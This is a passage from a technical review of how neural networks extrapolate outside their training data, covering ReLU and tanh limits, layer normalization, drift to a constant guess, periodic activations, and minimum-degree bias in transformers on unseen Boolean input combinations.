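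For physics-informed networks, one can also calculate the residual at any time from the equation and the network's output. For Burgers' equation, the average residual of the standard network that Fesser and colleagues trained rose from 0.008 in the training window to 1.2 after it, while its error rose from 0.003 to 0.53. A jump that large is a clear warning, but the residual is less useful for ranking networks. One network with special frequency inputs had a residual of 2.09 and an error of 0.54, while another had a smaller residual, 1.64, and a larger error, 0.77.

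The kernel formula also requires the target's coefficients a_k. These can be estimated by dividing the learned part of each mode by the fraction that the regression learns. On the circle, the regression learns half of frequency 10, so the estimate is twice the learned part. It learns about 1 percent of frequency 100, so dividing by that fraction multiplies any random error in the learned part by about 100. The training data therefore gives the least information about the modes with the largest unlearned fractions, and if the target contains these modes, they can account for most of the error after a shift.

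## What networks do far outside their training data

Far outside the training data, a network's output depends more on the shape of its activation function than on the target function. The output of a ReLU network becomes a straight line and that of a tanh network approaches a constant, so neither can continue a sine wave.

### Straight lines and plateaus

Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and follow its output along a ray from the origin. The inputs on the ray are tv, where v is a fixed direction and t is the distance. A unit with weights w and added constant b applies ReLU to

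t(w·v) + b.

If w·v is positive, t(w·v) + b eventually becomes positive and stays positive, and the unit outputs that value from then on. If w·v is negative, the unit eventually outputs zero. If w·v is zero, the output never changes. Each unit therefore switches on or off at most once, at t = −b/(w·v). Past the last switch, every unit's output is a straight line in t or a constant, so the weighted sum of all units is a straight line s·t + c, where the slope s and constant c depend on the direction v. In a deeper network, the second layer's inputs are then straight lines in t, and the same argument applies to it and to every later layer.

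In a tanh network, a unit's input tends to plus or minus infinity, so its output tends to 1 or −1. The next layer then receives nearly constant inputs and produces nearly constant outputs. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) has the same effect because it levels off at 0 and 1. Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that tanh and sigmoid networks with a single input approach their constants exponentially fast. The rate depends on the weights, however, and can be slow. For example, a unit that computes tanh(0.1x) reaches 0.96 only at x = 20.

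Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove both limits for networks of any depth and width. Because of these limits, no such network can continue a periodic function forever unless the function is constant. More training data doesn't help, because the limits hold for every setting of the weights.

Networks built from smooth relatives of ReLU can grow on both sides of their training data, even though a single unit grows on only one. GELU, which is common in language models, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so one unit grows on one side and goes to zero on the other. But a network usually has some units that grow to the right and others that grow to the left. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network of 64 units on x² between −3 and 3, and 34 units had positive input weights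 while 30 had negative ones. The network's output rose on both sides, reaching about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the target is 40,000. In a wider test, 14 of 15 networks grew on both sides, and the exception had only positive input weights.

### Where the straight line begins

The argument above leaves open how far out the last switch is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020; not the Xu of the frequency principle) answer this in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* for extremely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error. For every direction v there is a slope β such that the network's slope along the ray is within ε of β once t exceeds some constant divided by ε. The guaranteed deviation is therefore ten times smaller at ten times the distance. Roughly, this rate arises because a unit switches beyond distance t only if |w·v| < |b|/t, and the share of randomly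 drawn units that meet this condition shrinks like 1/t.

The constant depends on the training data and the direction, so the theorem doesn't rule out a long curved stretch outside the training range. But when Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the outputs of trained networks just outside that range, the lines explained more than 99 percent of the variation. This held for networks of various depths and widths.

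These results make quite specific forecasts possible. Suppose a ReLU network fits x² closely on [−3, 3]. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so the network should continue as roughly 6x − 9. The forecast is then too low by

x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)²,

which is 9 at x = 6 and 49 at x = 10. For a sigmoid network the direction of the error is just as clear, but the height of the plateau is harder to predict. One might guess 9, the target's value at the edge of the data. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on this target levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because its units reached their limits at different distances.

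### Ten years of settlement from two years of data

*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (Kumar, 2025) gives a practical example. Soil under a new building compresses quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In the example, the settlement after t years is 100(1 − e^(−t/2)) millimetres. Kumar trained three networks on 20 observations from the first two years. Each had two hidden layers of 32 units, and they differed only in their activation function. All three fitted the observations to within about 2 to 3 mm.

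| | Settlement at year 10 | Typical error, years 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True curve | 99.3 mm | |
| ReLU | about 290 mm | 104 mm |
| Tanh and sigmoid | 60 to 61 mm | 32 mm |

The tanh and sigmoid networks underestimated the settlement at year 10 by 39 percent. Their forecasts were slightly below the 63.2 mm that the true curve reaches at year 2. An engineer who trusted them would conclude that the building had stopped sinking when more than a third of the settlement was still to come.

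The ReLU forecast was almost three times the true value. Anyone who knew the activation function and the general shape of the curve could have predicted that it would be too high, but the size of the error is harder to predict. The true curve's slope at year 2 is 18.4 mm a year, and a straight line at that slope would reach 210 mm at year 10. To reach 290 mm, the network must have risen by about 28 mm a year on average. A network can fit the data to within a few millimetres and still have a final slope that is far off, and here the difference in slope added 80 mm over eight years.

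Physics-informed networks have the same problem. Kumar trained one with tanh units on a damped oscillation, sampling the residual at 30 points between t = 0 and t = 1. The network matched the oscillation up to t = 1, then drifted, and had lost it by t = 2.

### When the straight line is correct

If the target is linear, a ReLU network can extrapolate it exactly. Xu and colleagues prove this for the same very wide networks and a target β·x with d inputs. If the training inputs consist of d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives, the trained network equals β·x everywhere. They also show that the network converges to β·x as the number of examples grows if the support of the training distribution contains a connected region that every ray from the origin passes through, such as a cube around the origin.

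Ordinary linear regression on d input variables needs only d independent examples. A ReLU network needs more because it can also represent functions with bends. For instance, with a single input and training data between 1 and 2, x and |x| are identical on the data, and two ReLU units can represent either one. Distinguishing them requires negative inputs. In experiments, the error outside the data was small when the training inputs covered all directions, and much larger when some coordinates were always positive or one coordinate never changed. Photographs with raw pixel values don't cover all directions, because brightness is never negative.

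A ReLU network can continue a function with bends beyond its training data if that data includes all the bends. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval around zero continues it outside that interval with essentially no error. But a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth cannot reproduce the other forty-seven, even if it has enough units to represent them all.

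Other architectures extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks with the activation z² continued quadratic targets well, while four-layer ones did not, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that multiply internal signals together. With N factors, the output along a ray is a polynomial of degree at most N. The paper also states a theorem that such networks continue any quadratic target exactly if the data contains d perpendicular vectors and their negatives. That condition can't be sufficient by itself, because the target x₁x₂ is zero at (1, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives, so on those four points it is identical to a target that is zero everywhere.

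### Graph networks with the hard step built in

Linear targets matter because many complicated calculations consist of linear steps and a few fixed nonlinear ones. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why graph neural networks sometimes work on graphs much larger than those in training. A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by edges, like towns joined by roads. In each round, a graph network updates every node by applying a small ordinary network to each of its neighbours and combining the results, usually by adding them.

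Finding shortest routes is a good example. A classical method, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, repeatedly computes

new distance to u = the smallest value, over all neighbours v of u, of (distance to v + length of the edge from v to u).

If the graph network combines the results from each node's neighbours by taking the minimum, the small network inside it only has to learn to add two numbers, a linear function that ReLU networks can continue beyond the training data. If the graph network adds those results instead, the small network has to imitate the minimum, which it can do only near the training data. In experiments with unseen graph sizes, structures and edge lengths, the versions with the minimum built in had much lower errors. The choice mattered far less on graphs like those in training, so ordinary test accuracy would not have shown which version would work on different graphs.

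The same researchers prove a result of this kind for one simple task, finding the largest number of neighbours any node in a graph has. A wide one-round graph network that takes a maximum at the end learns this task exactly if the training graphs are varied enough. Rings don't meet this condition because every node has two neighbours, and networks trained on them had higher errors. For shortest routes, networks trained on very sparse or very dense graphs did worse than those trained on graphs of intermediate density.

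Designers can also put the nonlinear step into the inputs. To predict how planets move, a network has to calculate gravitational pulls, which fall with the square of the distance. Xu and colleagues computed the pull between each pair of bodies (up to a constant) and supplied it as an extra input. The network already had the masses and positions, so this added no information, but it left only linear steps to learn, and the errors on unseen masses and distances fell. In all three tasks, the designers already knew the nonlinear part of the answer.

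### Layer normalization limits the output

Layer normalization subtracts the average of a layer's signals from each signal and divides by their standard deviation. Far along a ray, each signal entering the normalization is roughly t(w·v), so the standard deviation grows in proportion to t, and the division cancels t. Later layers receive nearly the same numbers at a distance of 2,000 as at 1,000, so the output of a ReLU network with layer normalization levels off, much like that of a tanh network.

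Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a general version for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. Averaged over random initial weights, the trained network's output is

c₁K(x, x₁) + … + c_n K(x, x_n),

where K is the neural tangent kernel and the coefficients c_j depend only on the training data. Without layer normalization, K(x, x_j) can grow without limit as x moves away. Ziomek and colleagues show that for ReLU and similar activations there are training sets for which the expected output becomes arbitrarily large. With a single layer normalization anywhere in the network, K(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. It follows that |K(x, x_j)| ≤ C as well, so the expected output is never larger than C(|c₁| + … + |c_n|), for any training set and any input.

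That limit can be very high when two nearly identical training inputs have different target outputs, because fitting both requires large coefficients. The guarantee also depends on how the network is trained. Ziomek and colleagues prove that if we know only that a network fits the data as well as possible, its output can be arbitrarily large even with layer normalization.

A network with bounded output can still be wrong far from its training data. When Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on a straight line, the one without layer normalization continued the line, while the normalized ones levelled off and became increasingly wrong. The normalized networks did better on tasks where the output shouldn't keep growing. In one test, networks trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms had to predict a structural property of larger ones. Those with layer normalization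 explained 50 percent of the variation among the larger proteins, compared with 31 percent for the network without it. On small proteins the figures were about 60 and 58 percent, so layer normalization made much less difference there.

### Drift towards the best constant guess

A different pattern is common for inputs with many coordinates, such as photographs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that outputs drifted towards the best constant guess as inputs became less like the training data. That guess is the single output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. It is the average target for squared error, and the share of each class in the training data for a classifier that outputs probabilities.

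Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and two families of architecture. To measure how different a new dataset was from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The easier this was, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the best constant guess. Some of the networks also predicted their own uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty rose on less familiar data, which suggests that the outputs weren't just shrinking towards zero. The Amazon reviews dataset is weaker evidence than the others because they kept only new reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model is often less sure about those anyway.

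Kang and colleagues explain the drift toward a constant output by following the signal through the layers. Training inputs produce internal features that lie mostly in a small set of directions, and the next layer's weights respond strongly to those directions. An unfamiliar input produces features that fit these directions less well, so the signal shrinks, and keeps shrinking in later layers. The constants added in each layer don't depend on the input, so they increasingly determine the output. When Kang and colleagues replaced the features in a late layer with zeros, so that only the constants affected the output, it was close to the best constant guess. Their theory covers only part of this explanation. For a simplified deep ReLU classifier with two classes, they prove that the final constant depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It matches the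 best constant guess only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

There are exceptions. Adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make the network fail, produced larger features than normal images and moved the outputs away from the constant. The predictions of a network that estimates people's ages drifted towards the constant when the researchers blurred the photographs, but rose when they added speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have responded to the uneven texture as it does to wrinkles. If so, strange inputs move the outputs towards the constant only when they don't resemble something the network responds to.

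When a network's outputs do drift toward its best constant guess, a designer can use the drift to make a system cautious. Suppose a system earns 1 point for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. A network trained to predict the points for each option therefore has a best constant guess of −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so it declines if its outputs drift far enough toward that guess. A predicted reward of 1 for the right class falls below zero after moving only about 22 percent of the way to −3.5. In tests on four datasets, these networks declined more often as the inputs became less like the training data. They also scored higher than ordinary classifiers, which had no examples of declining and almost never declined.

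### Why both patterns can hold

Rocha and colleagues give three reasons why a network's outputs can drift to a constant instead of continuing in straight lines. Classifiers output probabilities, which cannot exceed 1; many networks contain normalization layers; and unusual inputs with many coordinates leave little signal beyond the constants the network adds. The last reason seems the most important, because Kang and colleagues saw features shrink similarly with and without normalization, and the limit on probabilities doesn't by itself push them towards each class's share of the training data.

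The formula for the ray, s·t + c, accounts for both patterns. Rotating or blurring a photograph changes its direction v but hardly changes its length t. If the new direction is unfamiliar, the features are weak and the slope s is small, so the output is close to the constant c. The straight-line theorems apply when the direction is fixed and the length grows without limit, so s·t eventually outweighs c even if the slope is tiny.

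For example, suppose that when an input is multiplied by t, a classifier's scores for two classes are 0.02t and 0.01t, and it gives each class a probability proportional to e^(score). The first class gets a probability of 50.2 percent at t = 1 and 99.995 percent at t = 1,000. A ReLU classifier can therefore be unsure about an unfamiliar image and almost certain about the same image with every pixel value multiplied by 1,000. Rocha and colleagues cite a proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident far from the data. Predicting which pattern will occur requires knowing whether the new inputs are larger than the training inputs or only different in direction.

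### Gaps between training points and agreement far away

Inputs outside the support can also lie between training points. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained 100 small ReLU networks on only two inputs, 0 and 1, whose correct answers were 0 and 1 respectively. All the networks learned both answers, but their predictions between the two inputs varied with the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. A preference for smooth functions makes repeated switching between the two answers unlikely, but it doesn't determine whether a single switch comes at 0.3 or 0.7.

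The predictions became much more consistent when Müller and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs. The noisy examples filled in part of the gap from both sides, leaving a narrower region where the networks could differ.

A popular way to detect unreliable predictions is to train several networks from different seeds (an ensemble) and treat their disagreement as a warning. This works when the uncertainty comes from the choice of seed. Far from the training data, however, all the networks may make the same mistake. Rocha and colleagues trained an ensemble of ReLU networks on a target that falls with the square of the distance from the origin, then tested it at unseen distances. The disagreement among the networks was only 9 percent of their error, because every network continued in a straight line in nearly the same direction.

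Six networks were similarly overconfident when trained to fit sin(x² + y²). Their training points lay 1 to 2.2 units from the origin, and at distances of 2.2 to 4 their errors were above 4, although the target stays between −1 and 1. Their disagreement with one another was less than a quarter of the error.

Distance from the training data was also a poor warning sign in this test. The target depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats every 2π in u. The training points cover u from 1 to 4.84, and the test points cover u from 4.84 to 16. About 56 percent of the test points have u between 7.28 and 11.12, which is the training range shifted by one period, or between 13.57 and 16, which is the part of the next shifted range that the test covers. The target repeats values from the training range there, so anyone who knows the period can get the answers from the training data. Yet these points were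 farther from the training data on average than the other test points, so a detector based on distance would rate them as riskier.

### Periodic activations

If the target repeats, one remedy is an activation function that repeats too. A plain sine is hard to train, according to Ziyin and colleagues, because shifting a unit's input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, which creates many equivalent poor solutions. They propose the Snake activation,

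x + sin²(ax)/a,

which has ripples but never decreases, since its slope is 1 + sin(2ax). The number a sets how fast the ripples are. They prove that for any continuous periodic function whose slope has at most a few jumps per period, and any tolerance, some Snake network with one hidden layer stays within that tolerance on the entire line.

Like the universal approximation theorem, this shows only that a suitable network exists. Training still has to find the right period from a limited window, and any error in the period puts the prediction further out of phase with each cycle. If the learned frequency is 1 percent too high, the prediction is half a cycle ahead after 50 cycles, with peaks where the target has troughs. The result also depends on Snake's parameter a. For a slow wave with a smaller, faster one on top, a network with a = 1 treated the fast wave as noise, while one with a = 16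 appeared to learn it. Ziyin and colleagues recommend values from 5 to 50 when the target is expected to be periodic, and about 0.5 for ordinary image tasks.

In a test on weekly temperatures on a Japanese island, a Snake network continued the yearly cycle with the correct period, while ReLU and tanh networks gave no meaningful forecast. The approach did worse on the US stock market. Ziyin and colleagues trained a Snake network on prices up to January 2020. It had the lowest error of the methods they compared over the next four months, but it also predicted a recession from May 2020 until about early 2022, and the market reached record highs in 2021. Share prices have no fixed period, so a bias toward periodic patterns can produce a confident but unfounded forecast.

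A network with periodic activations can fit the training data better without finding the right rule. On the target sin(x² + y²), networks with sine activations had training losses about 6 to 100 times lower than a ReLU network's. At unseen distances, the sine networks' errors were still between 1.10 and 1.31, worse than always predicting zero. The target is a sine of x² + y², but the units compute sines of weighted sums of x and y.

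### Periodic input features

Designers can also build periodicity into a network's inputs. When Aguilar and colleagues gave their network sin x and cos x, every input outside the training window had the same features as some input inside it, so the network no longer had to extrapolate. But this works only if the target function repeats every 2π. The same network's predictions outside the window were off by 99.8 percent when measured against the sine's Taylor polynomial, which isn't periodic.

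A designer who doesn't know the period can give the network waves of many frequencies. *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sines and cosines that complete 1, 2, 4, 8 and more cycles over an input range scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network was trained on inputs below 0.7. Beyond that point, it continued a signal of 24 cycles well but failed at 22.63 cycles, and at 17 cycles the results were poor and varied between random seeds.

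A trigonometric identity may explain this. Since sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b, a 24-cycle wave can be built from products of 8-cycle and 16-cycle waves, which go through all their values in the training data. A 17-cycle signal also needs the one-cycle wave, and the training data covers only 70 percent of that cycle. For 22.63 cycles, no exact combination of this kind exists.

Powell and colleagues also tried encoding each input as a string of binary digits. This worked much better at 22.63 cycles, though they don't claim to know why. The results again varied with the seed, and on a triangular wave the error ranged from 0.03 to 0.50, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average. The method works only up to the end of the scaled range, so the designer has to decide before training how far ahead the network will need to predict.

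Even with the right features, a network may fail to extrapolate. Aguilar and colleagues compared x² with 4^(x−1), which are equal at 1 and 2 and close in between, but differ by a factor of more than 2,600 at x = 10. Taking the logarithm of both the input and the output turns x² into a straight line. When trained on these logarithms for x between 1 and 2, a linear regression had an error of 3.2 percent between 2 and 10, while a neural network had an error of 83.3 percent. Unlike the sine and cosine features, logarithms don't bring distant inputs back into the trained range, so the network still had to extrapolate, and it did not continue the line.

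## What networks assume about combinations they never saw

A network whose inputs are all yes/no values can never receive a value that is out of range, but it can receive a new combination of values. Twenty yes/no inputs have about a million combinations, and a training set may omit every combination of a certain kind. Many functions then fit the training data equally well and differ only on the omitted combinations. For some networks, one can use a version of the idea behind spectral bias to calculate which of these functions training produces.

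### Functions of yes/no inputs as sums of products

Code each input as +1 or −1. Any function f of d such inputs is then a sum of products of inputs,

f(x) = Σ_S c_S · (the product of the inputs in S),

where S runs over all 2^d sets of inputs, including the empty set, whose product is 1. The coefficient c_S is the average, over all possible inputs, of f(x) times that product. Mathematicians call this a Fourier expansion because the products play the part of waves. With three voters, where +1 is a vote in favour, the majority is

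(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

For example, two votes in favour and one against give (1 − (−1))/2 = 1.

The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it, and it corresponds to frequency. If we flip one of the d inputs at random, a product of k inputs changes sign with probability k/d. A single input is therefore a low-frequency pattern, while the product of all d inputs, the parity function, changes sign at every flip.

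### The minimum-degree solution

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied what networks output on an omitted set of inputs after fitting all the others. They proposed that the networks learn the minimum-degree solution. Among all functions that fit the seen inputs, this is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree, with ties broken at the next degree down, and so on. There is always exactly one such function, because if two different functions tied at every degree, their average would also fit and would have a smaller sum at some degree.

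In the simplest case, one input never changes. If the target is x₁x₂ and x₁ is always 1 in training, the minimum-degree solution is x₂.

The three voters make a better example. Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote against in the training data. Then at least one of x₁ and x₂ is always 1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0, which rearranges to x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Multiplying both sides by x₃ gives x₁x₂x₃ = x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₃. Replacing the degree-3 product in the majority formula gives

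(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2,

which has degree 2. No function of degree 1 fits, because the third vote makes no difference when the first two voters are both in favour but decides the result when they disagree.

| Votes 1 and 2 | Vote 3 | True majority | Minimum-degree solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in favour | 1 or −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both against (unseen) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
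| Both against (unseen) | −1 | −1 | −3 |

An output of −3 is possible because these networks can output any real number and are trained on squared error. When the first two voters vote against, the sign of the minimum-degree solution always matches the third vote, so it gives the correct majority in half of those cases.

### Why high degrees are expensive

Abbe and colleagues prove that random-feature models, which train only the output weights of a layer of random units, learn the minimum-degree solution in the limit. Gradient descent from zero finds the function that fits the training data with the smallest sum of squared output weights. On average, a random unit's squared coefficient on a product of k inputs is of order 1/d^k, where d is the total number of inputs, so building that product with coefficient c requires output weights whose squares add up to about c²d^k. The proof assumes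 that d grows while the target depends on a fixed number of inputs, so each extra degree multiplies that sum by an ever larger factor.

A two-input example shows how quickly the preference sets in. Let the target be x₁x₂, and omit the inputs where both are −1. Every function of x₁ and x₂ that fits the remaining data has the form

αx₁x₂ + (1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

where α is the leakage, or the share of the true high-degree term that survives. If a constant, a single input and a product of two cost exactly 1, d and d² per squared coefficient, the total cost is (1 − α)²(1 + 2d) + α²d². It is lowest at α = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)², which is 12 percent for 15 inputs and 5 percent for 40. In experiments, the leakage of a random-feature model did fall when the number of inputs rose from 15 to 40. With 12 percent leakage, the output on the unseen pair is about −2.5, and the true value is 1.

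What a network learns also depends on its activation function. ReLU contributes unusually little to products of odd degree above 1, much as it did to odd frequencies on the circle, so a product of three inputs is about as hard for a ReLU model to learn as a product of four. Suppose the target is x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ and x₀ is always 1 in training. A ReLU model should replace the first product with x₁x₂, but it should not favor x₃x₄x₅ over x₀x₃x₄x₅. In the experiment, it gave those last two products equal coefficients, while a model with the activation (1 + z)⁶ learned the full minimum-degree solution.

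The other proofs concern linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. If the target contains c·x_k and x_k is always 1 in training, such a network can learn the constant c instead, and its output is then off by 2c when x_k is −1. Abbe and colleagues prove that this happens when the initial weights are small, in networks of any depth whose layers treat each input separately. They prove the same for fully connected networks with two layers, under a further condition on the initial weights. The network learns the constant added in its last layer first, because the gradient for that constant is large from the start, while all the other gradients are small as long as the weights are. For deeper fully connected networks, Abbe and colleagues conjecture the same result and support it with experiments.

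### Experiments with transformers

Abbe and colleagues tested transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, in experiments but have no proof for them. They used a 12-layer encoder, a type of transformer whose attention layers let each position in the input sequence draw on information from all the others. They trained it on every seen combination of 15 inputs, then calculated the coefficients of the function it had learned.

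One target was x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁, and the training data contained only combinations with x₁x₂x₃ = 1. On those combinations, x₁x₂ = x₃, x₂x₃ = x₁ and x₃x₁ = x₂, so the minimum-degree solution is x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂. On the unseen combinations, where x₁x₂x₃ = −1, this solution gives exactly the negative of the right answer. The transformer learned a function very close to the minimum-degree solution.

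Another target was the sum of all 15 products of three neighbouring inputs arranged in a ring, without the combinations in which the first three inputs are all −1. The minimum-degree solution replaces x₁x₂x₃ with

x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1,

which is 7 on the unseen combinations, where the product is −1. The squared error there is 64. Since one combination in eight is unseen, the average over all combinations should be 8, and the measured error was 8.14. This is an unusually precise forecast of a transformer's failure, and it requires only the target and a list of what the training data omits.

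The result was similar when the target was the majority of three voters hidden among 40 inputs. The transformer learned the minimum-degree solution with a little leakage. None of the four kinds of network tested recovered the true majority, even though the majority function is symmetric in the three voters and the minimum-degree solution is not.

### Where the prediction weakens

The preference is weaker in other networks. Ordinary ReLU networks with four hidden layers learned a mixture of the true function and the minimum-degree solution. So did mean-field networks, which have two layers and are scaled so that their hidden units change a great deal in training. Larger learning rates increased leakage in the ReLU networks, but it stayed below one half. Adding irrelevant inputs reduced leakage in the random-feature model but not in these networks.

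The prediction can fail when the target uses nearly all of the inputs. When one of four inputs was always 1, a transformer almost recovered the true product of all four. With a few irrelevant inputs added, it learned the minimum-degree solution instead.

Most language models use causal attention, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. This makes the result depend on where the relevant inputs are. Abbe and colleagues trained causal transformers without positional embeddings, the vectors that mark each symbol's place in the sequence, on the product of two out of 16 inputs, with one of the two always 1. When the target was the product of the first two inputs, the leakage was 0.55 if the first was constant and −0.02 if the second was. For the last two inputs, it was 0.47 or 0.06, depending on which one was constant. With positional embeddings, the largest leakage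 was 0.17.

Inputs with more than two values cause a different problem. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, give a case in which the target is simply the constant 1. The first input is always 1 in training, and every other input takes at least three values. A random-feature model with activation (1 + z)² should have no trouble with a constant, yet it converges to

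(2/5)x₁ + 3/5.

At x₁ = −4, for example, this gives −1. When inputs are ±1, their squares are always 1, so the squared terms that the activation produces just add to the constant. With three or more input values, the squares vary and the model has to cancel them, which makes the penalty on a constant about as large as the penalty on a multiple of x₁. The penalty is about d/6 times the squared coefficient for the constant and d/4 times the squared coefficient for x₁. Since the two coefficients must add up to 1, the total penalty is smallest when the constant is 3/5 and the coefficient of x₁ is 2/5.

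Pushkin and colleagues prove that the minimum-degree rule holds again if the random weights are extremely small, or if the inputs are complex numbers evenly spaced around a circle, of which +1 and −1 are the simplest case. For transformers with whole-number inputs, they found solutions of both minimum and higher degree. Coding a category as 1, 2, 3 rather than as yes/no answers can therefore change what a network does with unseen combinations.

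### A transformer that gets the AND of 20 bits right

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest counterexample. The target was the AND of 20 bits, which is 1 if every bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Half of the training examples were all ones, and the other half had a single zero among the first 15 bits. The test examples were the same except that the zero was always among the last five bits, which had never been zero in training.

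The minimum-degree solution ignores inputs that never change. Here it is

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₅ − 14,

which is 1 for all ones and 0 if one of the first 15 bits is zero. For a zero among the last five it is still 1, so it would get only the all-ones half of the test right. The transformer got 100 percent.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to which functions are simple for a transformer. A single attention layer can detect a zero anywhere in the input, and ignoring the last five positions would make the computation more complicated. They measure simplicity by the length of a program in RASP-L, a language designed to express what transformers compute easily, and the AND of all the bits takes one line. They add that fully connected networks do not behave this way.

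Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, since the target uses every input, and that the minimum-degree preference returns once there are enough irrelevant inputs. The experiment also used a causal transformer that saw only 16 different inputs, whereas Abbe and colleagues usually trained on every combination outside the omitted set. It therefore doesn't show which of these differences matters, but it does rule out a preference for low degree as a general law for transformers. To forecast what a transformer will do with an unseen combination, one has to consider which rules attention makes easy, as well as which have low degree.

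### Steering a transformer off the minimum-degree solution

A designer who knows that the minimum-degree solution is wrong has ways to avoid it. For the ring of 15 inputs, Abbe and colleagues penalized changes in the network's output when the inputs were rearranged. This restored most of the missing product and cut the error from 8.14 to 0.95. The penalty covered all rearrangements, even though most of them change the target, and this may explain some of the remaining error.

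In *Making Transformers Logical* (August 2026), Ma, Gordon and colleagues tried restricting attention instead, using a mask that holds one number for each pair of positions. A large negative number makes one position practically ignore another, and training can adjust the numbers. They set the mask by hand to suit each task. For example, when the task is to multiply two inputs, the mask lets those two interact and blocks the rest. For comparison, they used two methods to choose initial weights that produce the same attention pattern without a mask.

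| Accuracy on unseen combinations | Ordinary transformer | Pattern in initial weights | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | 0% | 0% and 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three | 60% | 64% and 70% | 100% |
| Ring of 15 inputs | 4% | 59% and 0.2% | 99% |

Accuracy on seen combinations was always at least 93 percent. The pattern in the initial weights had mostly disappeared within ten passes through the data, while the mask hardly changed during training. Masks with random or equal starting values did not reliably help, so the extra trainable parameters do not explain the gain. The mask also has to be strong, since at a quarter of full strength, accuracy on the product of two inputs was still zero.

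The mask worked less well on the target x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁. On the unseen combinations, the average squared error was 19.25 for a pure minimum-degree solution, 15.0 for the ordinary transformer and 5.4 for the masked one. The masked transformer's root-mean-square error was therefore still about half that of the minimum-degree solution.

It is not obvious why the mask works on the product of two inputs. The mask specifies which inputs matter but not how to combine them, and both x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 use only those two. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes knowledge of the task's structure, which is available for logic and arithmetic but much less so for language.

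### Sensitivity and its link to degree

Computing a function's degree requires its whole Fourier expansion, which has 2^n coefficients for n inputs. Sensitivity is easier to measure. It is the number of single-input flips that would change the output, averaged over all 2^n input combinations. If the outputs are not just ±1, each flip counts as a quarter of the squared change in output. Parity has sensitivity n, because every flip changes it, and a function that copies the first input has sensitivity 1. Majority has sensitivity of about 0.8√n for large n, because a flip changes the result only when the vote is close.

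Sensitivity is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by the degree of its product. Flipping one input changes the sign of exactly the products that contain it, so each squared coefficient counts once for every input in its product. For the majority of three, the three single votes contribute 3 × ¼ × 1 and the triple product contributes ¼ × 3, which gives 1.5. Counting flips gives the same answer. Two of the eight combinations of votes are unanimous, so no single flip changes the majority. In each of the other six, two different flips change it, so the average is 12/8.

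Preferences for low sensitivity and low degree are related, but they can favor different functions. In the voter example, the minimum-degree solution has a sensitivity of 2.5, higher than the true majority's. Of the functions that fit the training data, the one with the lowest sensitivity, about 1.1, contains the triple product. It outputs 0.5 or −0.5 on the unseen pair, where the minimum-degree solution outputs 1 or −3. Both outputs have the same sign as the third voter's vote, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two functions.

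### Why sensitive functions are brittle in transformers

Transformers can represent parity, but training rarely finds a solution that works on long inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to attention, which takes weighted averages over positions. With n positions, one bit typically contributes about 1/n of an average, so flipping it barely changes the result. To change the output, the network has to magnify that small difference, either with large weights or with layer normalization, which magnifies differences between nearly equal signals. For parity, the combined magnification has to keep growing as inputs get longer.

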